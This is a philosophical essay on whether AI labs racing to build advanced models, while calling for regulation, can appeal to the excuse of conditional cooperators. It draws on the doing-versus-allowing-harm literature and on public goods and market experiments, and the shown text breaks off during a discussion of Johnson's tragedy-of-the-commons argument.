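# Doing versus allowing harm: whether racing AI labs can claim the excuse of ordinary conditional cooperators

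## The level-playing-field defense and the difference between doing and allowing harm

The level-playing-field defense is the claim that people may continue a practice they want banned, because stopping alone would require a large sacrifice and achieve little. Versions of it arise when many people contribute to a harm that none of them can end alone. For example, a rich person may vote for higher taxes without giving the state extra money, and a climate campaigner may still drive. Some frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, make a similar claim. They ask for binding limits on the technology they are racing to build, but say they cannot hold back alone.

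Most people are lenient toward the taxpayer. Whether a lab can claim the same leniency depends largely on an older dispute in moral philosophy over whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

### The defense and its premises

People seldom state the defense in full. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: The practice is harmful, or dangerous enough that nobody should be free to carry it on as they like.

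Premise 2: A rule binding everyone would be better than the present situation.

Premise 3: As long as there is no such rule, whoever stops alone pays heavily for it.

Premise 4: Stopping alone would barely reduce the harm, since the others would carry on.

Premise 5: Nobody has to pay heavily to achieve next to nothing.

Conclusion: Until the rule comes, it is permissible to go on with the practice while asking for the rule.

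A person can consistently want a rule for everybody without accepting unilateral restraint, that is, holding back without any assurance that rivals will do so. A sincere user of the argument is a conditional cooperator, someone who does their part in a joint effort if enough others do theirs. A firm that quietly lobbies against the rule is not sincere and cannot claim to be only waiting for the rule. Premises 3 and 4 are also separate claims, although people usually treat them as one. A lab with a long lead might lose a fortune by stopping and still slow the whole field down, in which case premise 3 holds and premise 4 fails.

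The AI researcher Andrew Critch defends something close to this position in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* (2024). He is responding to critics who call labs hypocrites for admitting that AI could cause human extinction. He thinks these critics lump together very different kinds of conduct, and he distinguishes those kinds by imagining what a lab might say and do about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can).

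| Critch's label | What the lab tells the public | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| No hypocrisy | Nobody should build AGI without regulation, so we will not | Builds no AGI |
| Reformative hypocrisy | Nobody should be allowed to build AGI without adequate regulation, and there is none yet | Builds AGI, makes money from it and calls for regulation |
| Erosive hypocrisy | It should not be allowed, but it is, and regulation is hopeless | Builds AGI and makes no effort toward regulation |
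| Dishonest hypocrisy (feigned abstinence) | AGI should not be allowed | Builds AGI in secret |
| Dishonest hypocrisy (feigned opposition) | AGI should be regulated | Builds AGI openly and undermines regulation covertly |

Critch argues that the abstaining lab is not obviously the best. A reformative lab draws resources out of the dangerous activity and spends them on stopping it, much as a living body uses negative feedback to keep itself stable. This can be better for the world than abstaining, provided the lab puts enough into reform. He also warns that labs that only feign opposition can pass as reformative for a long time, so outsiders have to watch closely before they reward any lab.

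This goes further than premise 4. The ordinary defense is that stopping would do little good, whereas Critch claims that continuing can do good. That is an empirical claim about how much reform a lab achieves relative to the danger it adds, and the post contains no estimate of either. Critch also doesn't discuss whether building something that might kill people requires a stronger reason than declining to save them.

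The objection to the defense is that a principle excusing people from costly and fruitless help may not excuse them from refraining from harm. Premise 5 is plausible when the question is whether to help. A rich person who keeps her money has not created the needs that the treasury would have met with it, and it seems harsh to demand a large sacrifice from her for a barely visible result. A lab, however, is training a hazardous system that would not exist unless somebody trained it.

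In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot recalls an actual case of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous and killed a number of people. They did not want anyone dead; they wanted to earn a living, which Foot thinks plainly cannot justify what they did. Suppose one of the merchants had petitioned the government to ban the oil and had truthfully pointed out that rivals would take over his customers as soon as he stopped selling. Premises 1 to 4 would all be true of him, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was entitled to keep selling, so premise 5 fails as a general principle. A lab therefore needs something more than the premises that suffice for the taxpayer. The example does not show that the labs are like the merchants, who knew their product was poison and had nothing to set against the deaths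 except their income.

### What the distinction is

Doing harm means causing it through one's own conduct, and allowing harm means not preventing harm that has another source. Fiona Woollard illustrates the difference in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* with two cases. If Bob is drowning in a river and you could save him only by giving up your own life, you may let him drown. If Bob is standing on the bank and you could save your own life only by pushing him in, you may not push him. The stakes are the same in both cases, one life against another, but saving your own life justifies only letting Bob drown. According to what philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The doctrine does not imply that doing harm is always wrong.

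The same is true when the reason is other people's good instead of one's own. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot describes a jeep hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. In one version, the rescuers hear of a single person in trouble elsewhere but drive on, because the five would die if they stopped. In the other, a single person lies trapped on the narrow road ahead, in no danger except from the jeep, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks it clear that they may drive on in the first version but may not drive over the person in the second, although in both versions one person dies and five live. The river and jeep examples cover the two sorts of reason a lab is likely to give for continuing: that stopping would ruin it, and that continuing is better for the world.

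In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard and Frances Howard-Snyder point out that someone can do harm without intending it, as when a motorist kills a person by running her over without noticing. The harm doesn't have to be certain either. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim if the victim dies. A lab therefore cannot show that it is merely allowing harm by pointing out that it means well or that disaster is only possible.

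Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by tracing the harm back along a sequence of events and asking how the agent is related to that sequence. An agent who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm, while an agent who could stop a sequence already under way but lets it continue allows harm. Foot also counts enabling, which is removing an obstacle that was holding a sequence back, as a way of allowing harm, though other philosophers dispute this. The distinction between doing and allowing is not the same as the one between acting and not acting. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and nobody would say that he merely allowed it to be bad.

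One of Foot's examples is close to a lab's situation. She writes that we could not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning were only a side effect. The manufacturer has a good aim, does not want the victim dead and would no doubt prefer a cleaner process, but Foot still rules out the manufacturing because the fumes come from the factory. Her verdict does not automatically apply to a lab, however, because the manufacturer knows the fumes will kill, while a lab imposes a risk of uncertain size.

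A lab might reply that the harmful sequence is the race itself, which was under way before the lab joined, and that the lab merely fails to end it. This is partly right about the race as a whole, which no single company may be able to halt. But each new model also begins its own sequence, running from its training to whatever it goes on to do, and on Foot's account the lab that trains the model starts that sequence regardless of what its rivals do. (The simpler test of whether the harm would have happened without the agent fails when someone else is ready to cause it.) Foot's account also requires that a sequence an agent merely allows be in some way independent of that agent, but Woollard complains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that Foot never explains what kind of independence this is. That omission matters for a company whose products pass through many other hands before they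 hurt anyone.

### Why doing harm might need a stronger reason

According to Foot, the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because the two involve different rights. People have rights against interference and rights to certain goods and services, and interference typically takes more to justify than withholding help. This difference remains even when the duty to help is very strict. Foot observes, for example, that it is not permissible to commit murder to feed one's starving children.

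The American philosopher Warren Quinn, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), accepted that the rights differ in strength and tried to explain why. He draws the line in a slightly different place, by asking whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, but the more important part of his paper concerns ownership of one's body. Suppose others could rightly injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than she stood to lose. She might still be safe most of the time, but only because of the balance of gains and losses, and her refusal would count for nothing. Quinn argues that her body would then really belong to the community, to use as its overall interest required. For a person to have a real say over her body, her right against harm must be able to outweigh the greater needs of others.

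This bears on the defense more directly than the discussion of sequences does. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about costs and benefits, and Critch's case for reformative hypocrisy also rests on costs and benefits. If Quinn is right, weighing these may well settle whether a lab has to help somebody, but it cannot by itself settle whether the lab may harm somebody who never agreed to it.

Howard-Snyder pointed out that Quinn does not show why the right against harm must come first. Rights could be ranked in many other ways that still give people a say over their bodies, for instance by giving rights over the upper half of the body precedence over rights over the lower half. Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. Doing harm imposes on the victim, and a moral requirement to rescue others imposes their needs on the rescuer. A person needs some protection against both if her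 body or her money is really to belong to her. On this view, a rich person who keeps her money can appeal to her protection against other people's needs. A lab can less easily make that appeal when the people it endangers only want it to leave them alone.

Quinn also argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when the justification fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a break-in. Your right that the police not enter your home without permission is easier to override than your right that ordinary citizens stay out, since the police can have good reasons that your neighbors lack. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbor. Quinn held that blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

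If the objection succeeds, the labs need stronger reasons to justify racing. A lab that lacks them is not necessarily more blameworthy than a miser who lets people starve. It may still deserve heavy blame because the harm it could expect to cause is so large or because its motives are poor, but those are separate grounds that need their own evidence.

### The case against the distinction

Many philosophers think all of this rests on a mistake. The best-known attack is James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), which argues against the view that doctors may let patients die but may never kill them. Rachels describes two men, each of whom will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in planning to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches him drown, ready to push his head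 back under if necessary. Jones could plead that he only let the child die, but Rachels thinks this plea is worthless. Since the cases differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, he concludes that this difference has no moral importance in itself. He suggests that killings usually look worse because killers usually have worse motives. *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) extends the argument to famine, claiming that letting people die is just as bad as killing them.

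The verdict on Smith and Jones is hard to resist, but what follows from it is less clear. Foot answered that Jones breaches a duty of care toward a child, that Smith breaches a duty not to kill, and that two different wrongs can happen to be equally bad. Another answer draws on Quinn's point about blame. Neither man has any justification, so comparing them cannot reveal a difference in how much justification each would need. Trammell, whom Woollard quotes, compared the method to tasting two wines after mixing both with green persimmon juice. If they then taste alike, that does not prove they are the same wine.

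Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, objected to the form of the argument. He pointed out that anyone who argues from a matched pair of cases assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere. This depends on what he called the Additive Assumption, on which the moral status of an act is a sum and each factor contributes its own fixed amount. If that were right, changing one factor and holding the others constant would always change the total. But factors might combine in other ways. If they multiplied, a factor could double a large quantity and leave zero unchanged. The method also yields contradictory results. Rachels's bathtub cases seem to prove that the distinction never matters, while other pairs, built with as much care, seem to prove that it does.

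Kagan's reply defends the distinction against Rachels, but it also weakens any attempt to use the river case against the labs. Pushing Bob in is worse than leaving him there, which shows that the distinction matters in that case. It does not show that the distinction matters in the same way between a company training a model and a citizen filling in a tax return, where the costs, the number of people involved and the conduct of others all differ. How much it matters there depends on the other factors in the particular case.

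Jonathan Bennett offers a different challenge, arguing that people are really responding to how easy the harm was to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett grants that killing is usually easy to avoid and that saving people is often difficult, which would explain why killing usually seems worse. When the difficulty and everything else are equal, he sees no moral difference between killing and failing to save. This is about the most favorable theory a lab could hope for, since it makes how hard it is to stop central. If stopping really would ruin the company, then on Bennett's view the company is in roughly the same position as a person who could help others only by ruining herself.

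Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so for them the objection to the defense has no independent force. If a lab's continuing leads to better results than its stopping, the fact that the lab created the hazard does not count further against it. This does not rescue the comparison with the taxpayer, because the defense appeals to the ordinary view that people may keep most of what they have while others go without, and a consequentialist like Rachels in 1979 does not share that view. He would withdraw the leniency from the taxpayer rather than extend it to the lab. A consequentialist can still defend someone whose sacrifice would truly achieve nothing, but then the whole case rests on premise 4, and premise 3 matters only as one more loss to count in the total.

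In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard argues that any nonconsequentialist theory of right action needs either the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing or something to replace it, because even stating such a theory requires a distinction between respecting a value and promoting it. If she is right, a defender of the labs cannot answer the objection by dropping the doctrine while keeping the taxpayer's ordinary permission to withhold help. The defender must still explain how keeping one's own money differs from taking someone else's life, and must apply that explanation to the labs as well.

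### Justification and excuse

The defense itself is ambiguous. When a lab's supporters say that it cannot be expected to stop alone, they may mean that continuing is not wrong, or that it is wrong but understandable. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction famous in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961). Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse denies, at least in part, being responsible for it. A person who destroys a neighbor's house to stop a fire from spreading through the town has a justification, because the act was permissible in the circumstances. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened to beat her has, on the usual view, an excuse. She should have told the truth, but we blame her less, or not at all, because of the threat. Erin Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse* (2018), adds that we evaluate people as well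 as their acts, and that blame can mean disappointment or sadness as well as resentment.

The line between justification and excuse is not perfectly sharp. According to Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused*, considerations that philosophers usually treat as excuses, such as duress and ignorance, can sometimes affect whether an act was permissible. The difference between doing and allowing harm may also still matter when someone claims an excuse instead of a justification. Malm (1991) explains why duties not to cause harm are stricter in terms of the reasons that can justify or excuse breaking them, so a reason that excuses a failure to help might not excuse an injury.

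Still, a justification and an excuse need different support. If the defense is a justification, a lab's reasons for continuing must be strong enough to permit what it does to other people. The conclusion above is a claim of this kind, since it uses the word "permissible", and so is Critch's argument that reformative hypocrisy can be the better course. If the defense is an excuse, it requires evidence that competitors or investors left the people in charge so little choice that it would be unfair to blame them fully for the decision. They must also admit that the decision was wrong.

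An excuse also fits a single act better than a plan. The frightened witness may deserve no blame for one lie. But if she announced that she would go on lying at every trial next year, and had asked parliament to do something about gangs, we would want to know what she had done in the meantime to escape the threat. A lab that announces next year's training runs is in much the same position, and it needs a justification unless it can answer that question.

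## The advocate of higher taxes who pays no extra

Imagine a woman with $10 million who campaigns for a 2% wealth tax on fortunes like hers. The tax would cost her $200,000 a year. Parliament has not passed it, and she pays only what the law requires. When a newspaper calls her a hypocrite, she answers that she wants all rich people to pay the tax and never offered to pay it alone.

The level-playing-field defense looks about as strong here as it ever does. The advocate withholds a gift but takes nothing from anyone. She did not cause the illness and poverty that the tax would relieve, and her $200,000 would make almost no difference to a national budget. She also has a good claim to be a conditional cooperator, because she already pays the same taxes as other people of her means and would pay more if her campaign succeeded.

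The point about the budget is weaker than it sounds, because her money would pay for the same number of nurses whether it reached the treasury as a gift or as a tax. A law would add other people's money to hers, but it would not usually make her own money go further. (There are exceptions, since a lone donor cannot found a national health service.) Premise 4, that acting alone would achieve little, is therefore true only if we measure her gift against the whole problem. The gift would still matter to the patients those nurses treated. Her better argument is that it would be unfair for her to bear a heavy cost that equally rich neighbors escape.

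### Whose money it is

This argument assumes that she owns all of the $10 million. Someone who thinks people fully own whatever they acquire through work, gifts and voluntary exchange will accept this assumption. On that view, the treasury has no claim to the $200,000 until a law creates one, and until then she is only declining to help.

Others think that property is a product of law. Nobody could hold a fortune of this size without courts, contracts, police and rules of inheritance, so a person owns only what just laws, including tax laws, would leave her. If just laws would take 2%, she is keeping $200,000 this year that already belongs to other people. A harsher version of the argument depends on how the fortune was made. If her grandfather made it by cheating his workers, keeping it looks more like keeping stolen goods than like declining to give.

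Even then, it is not obvious that she does harm. A borrower who refuses to repay a loan wrongs the lender, but if the lender falls ill and cannot afford treatment, the borrower did not cause the illness. The property objection more clearly removes the protection against other people's needs that Woollard's account gives her, since that protection covers only money that is really hers. She might reply that nobody can pay a debt before someone has fixed the amount, which is partly what tax laws are for. But this reply is weaker for her than for most people, because she has campaigned for a specific figure.

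So the tax case is a clear case of allowing harm only on some views of property. If the objection succeeds, it makes the taxpayer's position worse, but the labs' position doesn't change. No comparable theory holds that the lives of the public belong in part to an AI company.

### The public goods game

Economists study choices like the taxpayer's with an experiment called the public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens, worth real money, and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player's earnings are therefore

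20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

A player who gives away a token worth 1 gets 0.4 back, so she loses 0.6. The group as a whole receives 1.6. The table shows what happens when each player gives either everything or nothing.

| Choices | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep | – | 20 | 80 |
| One gives, three keep | 8 | 28 | 92 |
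| Three give, one keeps | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four give | 32 | – | 128 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by keeping everything, whatever the others do, but all four players earn more if everyone gives than if everyone keeps. So a purely selfish player might sincerely vote for a rule that forces everyone to contribute.

The game reproduces the taxpayer's situation in two other ways. A lone giver loses 12 tokens, but her gift still does some good, because the other three players gain 24 between them. And a player who keeps everything leaves the others no worse off than if she had never played. They only miss out on the extra she could have given them.

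Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used this version of the game to measure how many people will contribute if others do. They recruited 44 students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, and put them in groups of four. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Each then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table determined the actual contribution, so students who filled it in carelessly or dishonestly risked losing money. They played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

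Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Six gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, and less as they rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Other experiments show a similar broad pattern. In a survey of the experimental literature, Gächter (2007) reports that many people cooperate if they believe others do and that a significant fraction free ride.

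These results give the taxpayer some support. Many people do act on "I will if the others will" when their own money is at stake, so it isn't just an excuse for not paying. But only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, which Fischbacher and colleagues call "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias". They think this explains why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. Each person gives slightly less than the others gave last time, the others do the same, and cooperation breaks down even though most of the players were willing to cooperate. This is a good reason to want a binding rule, and also to be careful with people who say they are only waiting for others, since they may expect others to give somewhat more than they would give themselves.

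Politics has no real counterpart to the table of contributions. A free rider can tell reporters that she will pay when everybody pays, and nobody can check what she would have entered in each row. A taxpayer's vote for higher taxes comes fairly close, because she has to pay if her side wins.

### The same choice described as a harm

In the ordinary game, keeping one's tokens means withholding a benefit. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994), the economist James Andreoni asked what would happen if subjects heard the same choice described as hurting other people.

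Andreoni recruited 80 economics students and had them play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round and 60 tokens per person per round. Half of them read the usual instructions, which said that a token they kept earned them one cent and a token they gave to the group earned half a cent for each of the five members. The other half read that a token they kept earned them one cent but reduced the earnings of each of the other four by half a cent, while a token they gave up earned half a cent for themselves alone. He also gave these students an automatic 120 cents per round, which made the payoffs the same under both sets of instructions. A student earned 60 cents if everyone kept everything and 150 cents if everyone gave everything.

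| | Told that giving helps the others | Told that keeping hurts the others |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, first round | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Tokens contributed, last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Tokens contributed, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Students contributing nothing, average round | 34.5% | 63.5% |

The students in the right-hand column held back about half as much as the other students. We would expect them to have held back more if people were more reluctant to harm others than to leave them without help. Confusion does not seem to explain the result, since 79 of the 80 students correctly answered questions afterwards about which choices would earn them the most. Andreoni concluded that people get more satisfaction from doing a good deed than from not doing a bad one.

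The finding is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Andreoni reviewed seven earlier psychological studies. In the one most like his, 85% of subjects cooperated when the choice was about a public good and 65% when it was about a public bad, which agrees with his result. Of the other six, which he thought less comparable, one also agreed with him, four found no significant difference and one found slightly more cooperation when subjects were told to "take some". Donation experiments can also produce the opposite result, as in one with German students, where describing the choice as taking money from a charity made people more generous.

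Even if the result does hold, the instructions presented the two groups of students with different starting points, so a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm can't use their identical payoffs to show that it is only a matter of wording. Under the usual instructions, the other players start with their own tokens, and a student who keeps hers fails to add to them. Under the altered instructions, the others start with an extra 120 cents, and a student who keeps her tokens reduces that amount. Whether she is refusing to give or taking something away depends on whether the others were entitled to the 120 cents, which Andreoni could decide when he wrote the instructions. The dispute about the rich woman's fortune is also about entitlement.

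One can often redescribe withholding money as taking it by changing the starting point for who owns what, because ownership depends partly on rules people have made. This is much harder with injury and death, because a lab whose model does not kill someone has not thereby given that person anything.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Labs often argue that if they hadn't trained a model, a rival would have trained a similar one anyway. The taxpayer doesn't need this argument, and nobody else would have kept her money if she had paid it in tax. Whether such replaceability can justify anything is a philosophical question, but researchers have also studied experimentally how it affects behavior.

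Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on whether people justify selfish choices by arguing that someone else would do the same thing if they didn't. In their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that subjects did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, subjects were more inclined to act selfishly if another subject could otherwise do so. In the 2023 paper of the same title, they were more cautious and wrote only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

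A later experiment gives less reason for optimism about norms. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Andreas Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which each trade earned the traders money and canceled a donation for measles vaccines. Of the 1,022 participants, 841 rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of donating €1.50 to UNICEF. The economists varied how much an individual could achieve by abstaining. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so a trader who refused could reduce the number of canceled donations. In another, any trader could serve the entire market, so others could make the trades that one person refused.

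The share of traders who tried to make trades that earned them a tiny amount and did comparatively large damage was 16% when they were not replaceable and 83% when they were fully replaceable. The economists checked whether this was just a few unscrupulous people taking over the market, and found the same difference in groups made up only of people with average scruples. They also showed some traders information from earlier sessions suggesting that many others would be trading, which led them to trade more.

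The traders rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, including the one in which nearly everybody did it. If they had thought that being replaceable justified the trades, we would expect them to have rated trading as more acceptable when they were replaceable. Instead, they seem to have still thought the trades wrong and made them anyway. They had little excuse either, because the temptation was only a few cents.

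Experiments on markets and morals are easy to misread. In a study by Falk and Szech, 45.9% of people were willing to have a mouse killed for €10 when they decided alone, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but after further tests they attributed it to repeated decision-making, which occurred only in the market. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had their non-market group decide as often as their market group.

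The newest evidence comes from outside the laboratory and shows a smaller effect. In *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, Matthias Holzmann (2026) describes a survey experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, on 2,414 people representative of the German adult population. Participants chose between a cheap product and a cleaner, more expensive one in three pairs: an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand or from Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. They received the difference in price if they had chosen the cheap product, while choosing the cleaner one funded a cut in carbon emissions. Some participants also read that if they did not buy the cheap product, someone else might.

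Reading this raised the share choosing the ordinary shirt by 7.2 percentage points and the share choosing the flight by 6.7 points, but had no significant effect on the choice of apples. Other participants read only neutral background facts, such as that the shirts were also available to other customers, and the excuse did not have a significantly larger effect than these facts. A different excuse, that the product might go to waste if they left it, made people between 8 and 12 points more likely to choose the cheap option in all three cases.

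A second experiment by Holzmann comes closer to the level-playing-field defense, because participants also voted on a rule. They could buy up to two products, each of which earned them €2 and canceled the offsetting of 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Some had a market to themselves, while others shared one with a second buyer, who could take whatever the first one left. Everyone then voted on whether to put a price on the emissions. The defense implies that people who cannot achieve much by holding back alone should be especially keen on a rule that binds everyone, but participants in the shared markets were no keener than the others. Their support was about the same when the revenue went back to participants or to climate projects, and about 5 points lower when it went to the state budget. Holzmann suggests that some voters thought an effective price would unfairly shut other people out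 of buying. Even if that worry is reasonable, it means that people who feel replaceable do not automatically become advocates of regulation, so we cannot infer that a company wants a rule from the fact that it cannot stop the practice alone.

The general finding that people look for excuses to act selfishly has held up reasonably well. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated three leading experiments on this. They fully reproduced the one in which people avoid learning how their choice affects others, and broadly reproduced the main findings of the other two, with smaller effects.

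These experiments cannot show whether a person may use the excuse. A moral principle is not refuted when 83% of people break it, especially when they themselves say that what they are doing is inappropriate. The experiments can test factual claims on which the defense relies, such as that there are many conditional cooperators, or that people who plead replaceability believe it makes their conduct acceptable. They may also bear on blame, since it can be unfair to condemn one person harshly for giving in to a pressure that almost everyone gives in to. But applying even these findings to labs requires care, because the participants were students and consumers deciding about small sums, whereas a lab has lawyers, a board and months to think, and puts far more at risk than a donation.

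### A pause in AI development as a public good

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. The philosopher Tim Juvshik responded in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (2023), which treats such a pause as a public goods problem. He compares it to a city subway. Every resident benefits if everyone pays a little toward it, but each would rather ride without paying. Likewise, everyone has an interest in careful AI research, but a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors, who benefit from the safer development without pausing themselves. Juvshik concludes that good intentions will not be enough and that governments need enforceable rules, with heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

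He is not trying to excuse the labs. He notes that philosophers tend to regard free riding as unethical because free riders do not reciprocate when others contribute their share. But this criticism applies only if others are contributing. If no rival has paused, a lab that keeps training is not exploiting anyone's sacrifice. It resembles a player who keeps her 20 tokens when everyone else keeps theirs, and few people would blame her much. Anyone who accepts the subway comparison is therefore close to accepting the defense.

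The objection to this comparison is that a resident who skips the fare leaves the subway with slightly less money, while a lab that trains a hazardous model adds a hazard. In the public goods game, a player who keeps his tokens withholds a benefit from the others but cannot push them below 20 tokens. An AI system, by contrast, could leave the people it injures far worse off than before. Most of them did not join the race and cannot protect themselves by offering to cooperate. Fairness between rivals explains why one lab might resent stopping while another continues, but it is a poor justification for endangering bystanders.

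This objection doesn't undermine Juvshik's practical conclusion. If labs are endangering people and not merely declining to contribute, the case for enforceable rules is stronger, and his point about competitors' incentives holds either way. His choice of parallels is less consistent. Besides the subway, he discusses climate change, which he calls "a particularly close parallel" because neither greenhouse gases nor the risks of AI stay within the country that produces them. But a country that keeps burning coal emits gases whose effects other people have to live with, while a passenger without a ticket only declines to contribute.

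## The herder and the carbon emitter

The climate campaigner who still drives puts carbon dioxide into the air, adding to a warming that hurts other people, whereas the rich taxpayer only withholds a gift. People often treat the two cases as alike because both people want a rule for everyone that they don't yet follow themselves. In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012), the philosopher John Broome lists the fact that we cause the harm first among his reasons for calling emissions unjust. Carbon dioxide comes out of our chimneys and exhaust pipes because of things we do, while someone who gives nothing to a poverty charity fails to prevent a harm. Foot's account also counts driving as doing harm, since the driver starts the sequence that leads from her engine to the atmosphere.

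Critics of the labs therefore cannot say that taxpayers and emitters merely allow harm while labs do it. If the campaigner may keep driving until the law changes, then some people who add to a harm can use the level-playing-field defense. Whether the labs can use it too depends on what, if anything, makes her driving permissible.

### Johnson's argument

In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), Baylor Johnson defends something close to the driver's position. He starts from a parable Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, in which herders share a pasture with no rules for its use. A herder who adds an animal keeps all its meat, milk and wool, while everybody shares the damage to the grass, so she has a reason to add animals even after she notices the pasture is failing. Johnson defines a tragedy of the commons as a situation in which many people independently use a resource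 that can run out, and their combined use threatens it although no one person's use does.

Johnson rejects the view, held by most people, that each herder ought to cut her herd to a size the pasture could bear if everyone did the same, whatever the others do. No single herd harms the pasture, he argues, so a herder's only reason to cut back is to help save it, and she cannot reasonably expect to do that alone. The others still have the same incentives, so the grass she spares will feed the animals of people who are less scrupulous, do not understand the danger, or doubt that everyone else will hold back. If her living depends on the pasture, she may go out of business and leave it to them. Johnson concludes that nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that cannot achieve its purpose.

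He argues that every user of a commons still has a duty to work for an agreement with monitoring and penalties, without waiting for someone else to begin. Once the agreement exists, she must keep to it even if she suspects that a few people are cheating. Such an agreement would change everyone's incentives. Working for one is not self-defeating in the way that lone restraint is, because a neighbor's sheep can eat the grass a herder spares, but nobody can use up her efforts to organize the others.

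Johnson mostly uses "agreements" to mean laws and treaties, and he applies the argument to companies as well as individuals. He writes that we cannot expect firms to volunteer for costly measures that put them at a disadvantage, but that firms deserve condemnation if they fight agreements that would "level the playing field."

This adds a condition to the level-playing-field defense. The philosopher Mark Budolfson also defends a version of premise 5 in discussing emissions. He argues that the familiar idea that nobody is required to do what they know to be both burdensome and futile is true, properly understood. That idea excuses Johnson's herder only if she does something useful instead. A lab would meet Johnson's condition by campaigning seriously for binding limits, but not by merely saying it favored them.

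### What one more animal costs the others

According to Johnson, when there are X animals on the pasture, adding one brings its owner a benefit of 1 and a loss of only 1/X. This explains why she adds it, but it leaves out what she does to everyone else.

Suppose 100 herders share a pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 1.5 worth of damage to the pasture, split equally among all 100, so each herder loses 0.015. The owner gains a net 1 − 0.015 = 0.985, and the other 99 together lose 99 × 0.015 = 1.485.

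| What happens | Effect on the herder | Damage to the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| She adds an animal | +0.985 | 1.485 |
| She holds back, and the grass is left alone | 0 | 0 |
| She holds back, and a neighbor adds an animal instead | −0.015 | 1.485 |

If all 100 add an animal, each gains 1, loses 1.5, and ends up 0.5 worse off. Yet each does better by adding one, whatever the others do. The incentives are the same as in the public goods game, but the herder who adds an animal does more than withhold a benefit. She takes 1.485 from her neighbors to gain less than 1.

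Her restraint can also help the others. If no other animal eats the grass she leaves, holding back spares them the full 1.485, which is more than she gives up. This is only about a hundredth of the damage that 99 extra animals would do, but the others still keep it. If a neighbor's animal eats the grass instead, she spares them nothing and passes her profit to the neighbor. The claim that lone restraint achieves nothing therefore depends heavily on whether a neighbor's animal eats the grass.

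Someone who cuts her carbon dioxide emissions mostly has no such neighbor. Johnson notes that her cut gives nobody else an incentive to emit more. It might make fuel slightly cheaper and lead others to burn more, but they are unlikely to burn everything she saved. He replies that she still bears the whole burden of cutting back and shares the benefit with everyone. That is true, and it explains why few people volunteer, but it does not show that those who do are wasting their effort.

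The same question arises for a lab that says its rivals would carry on without it. If they would train the same models whether or not it stopped, then stopping removes one hazardous model from the total, just as a herder who holds back saves some grass if no one else grazes it. The comparison with the herder whose neighbor steps in holds only if the lab's rivals would do more because it had stopped, for example by hiring its researchers and taking over its customers. The lab might also argue that any one of its rivals' models would be enough to cause the same disaster, but that claim needs its own evidence.

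### Pebbles on a pile

Johnson considers an objection. Suppose people each throw one pebble onto a pile that is building up on an innocent person. No single pebble hurts him, but enough of them will crush him, and nobody can save him just by not throwing. If holding back alone is pointless for a herder, it seems equally pointless here, yet we think it is wrong to throw.

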